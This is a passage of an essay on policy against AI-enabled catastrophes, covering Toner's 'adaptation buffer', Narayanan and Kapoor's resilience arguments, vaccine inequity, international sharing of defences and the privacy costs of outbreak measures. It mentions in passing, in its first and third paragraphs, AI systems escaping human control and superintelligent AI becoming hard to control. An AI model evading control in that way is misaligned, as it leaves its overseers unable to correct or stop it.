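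Toner describes an "adaptation buffer" between when the first AI model gains a dangerous skill and when that skill becomes widely available. She proposes that governments use this time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses and help power companies secure their networks. She supports modest delays, such as keeping new models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. She concedes that the approach may fail if progress is very fast or several threats arrive together, and that it does not address AI systems that escape human control.

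Her argument depends on how long the buffer lasts, and open models now trail closed ones by months rather than years. A government can buy masks in that time, and a software company can fix the worst flaws in its products. Improving ventilation in a country's schools and offices takes much longer. Governments would have to begin that work before they saw the dangerous model, which is possible because clean air also reduces ordinary flu.

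Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands makes society brittle. One stolen model or one cheaper training method would defeat the whole policy, and if most companies relied on the same few models, one weakness would expose them all. They prefer resilience, which means acting in advance to limit harm when something goes wrong. They admit that some of what they recommend, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

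Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), defines a government measure as extraordinary if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Mass surveillance does the first two by its nature. Most of their examples concern hacking. Programs that find software flaws automatically have surpassed human experts for years, and because anyone could use them, they became standard tools for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

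Their argument is weaker on biology. They write that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism that uses AI. Those measures may work equally well against each attempt, but they leave more risk if AI increases the number of attempts or the skill of the people making them. The measures they name, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, also lower p rather than d. They therefore disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly over whether to control the model or the laboratory supplies.

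People who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology can still accept much of their policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes that view but argues that their conclusions may be right, because dangerous AI makes it more urgent to build defences. The harder problem is that governments rarely pay for these defences. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the number of people who must cooperate. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, but protecting hospitals takes legislation, money and the work of many agencies.

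### Weapons with no affordable defence

Some weapons may have no defence that a country can afford. Bostrom writes that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes reasonably cheap, and that this may never happen for nuclear weapons. Missile defences would not stop a bomb in a lorry. People outside the blast area could escape much of the fallout by staying indoors for the first day, but those near the explosion would die whatever the government had prepared, so d stays close to one.

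Prevention works best against nuclear weapons, because governments can guard the material. Pathogens are harder to keep out of reach but easier to defend against. Prevention and defence therefore make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well at present. Both would fail in Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where the materials are common and no vaccine or filter helps. Someone who thinks such a technology is likely still has a reason to want strong preventive policing.

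Defences also reach poor countries late. By the end of 2021, when many rich countries were already giving third doses of Covid-19 vaccine, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a first dose. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that nearly 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of 40 per cent vaccination by then. A pathogen that one country contains can therefore still cause a catastrophe elsewhere, and it can evolve there and return.

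### Whether states could share defences

States have shared defences even with their rivals. During the Cold War the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to a campaign led by an American. More recent agreements involve an exchange. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to foreign laboratories because companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later the members of the World Health Organization agreed that companies receiving flu samples must give something in return, and the organization has since signed contracts that reserve roughly a tenth of future pandemic flu vaccine.

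The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 extends this bargain to other diseases. During a pandemic, participating companies would make a fifth of their output available to the World Health Organization, at least half of it as a donation. States left the details to an annex, which they had to settle before they could open the agreement for signature. The United States, which has some of the largest vaccine makers, stayed out.

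Sharing defences is easier to agree on than disarmament in one respect, because a state that disarms is in danger if its rival doesn't, while a state whose rival fails to deliver promised vaccines still has the ones it made. Software repairs are even easier to share, since an update protects everybody who installs it and costs nothing to copy. The tools that find the flaws are harder to share. Anthropic vets users of its least restricted models together with the American government, so a power company in Brazil may need Washington's approval to test its own systems with them. American and Chinese experts have at least discussed cooperation against small groups that misuse AI, in essays that Brookings published as *AI risks from non-state actors*.

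Some defensive work creates risks of its own. Scientists who develop vaccines against the worst pathogens have to handle them, which gives more people the kind of access Bruce Ivins had. Other governments may also suspect that their laboratories are making weapons. States could reduce that suspicion by running the laboratories jointly or opening them to visits.

Most defences require little from citizens. An air filter works without identifying the people in the room, and a sewage sample combines waste from thousands of people. Policing requires information about individuals because it has to find the attacker, while a defence only has to recognise the pathogen or the software flaw.

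Measures that governments introduce during an outbreak can be much more intrusive than better ventilation or stored masks. Singapore told its people that it would use their contact-tracing data only to trace infections, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou tried to stop protests about frozen savings by turning the health codes of more than a thousand bank customers red, which barred them from travelling. With ventilation and masks already in place, fewer outbreaks would grow large enough to justify such systems.
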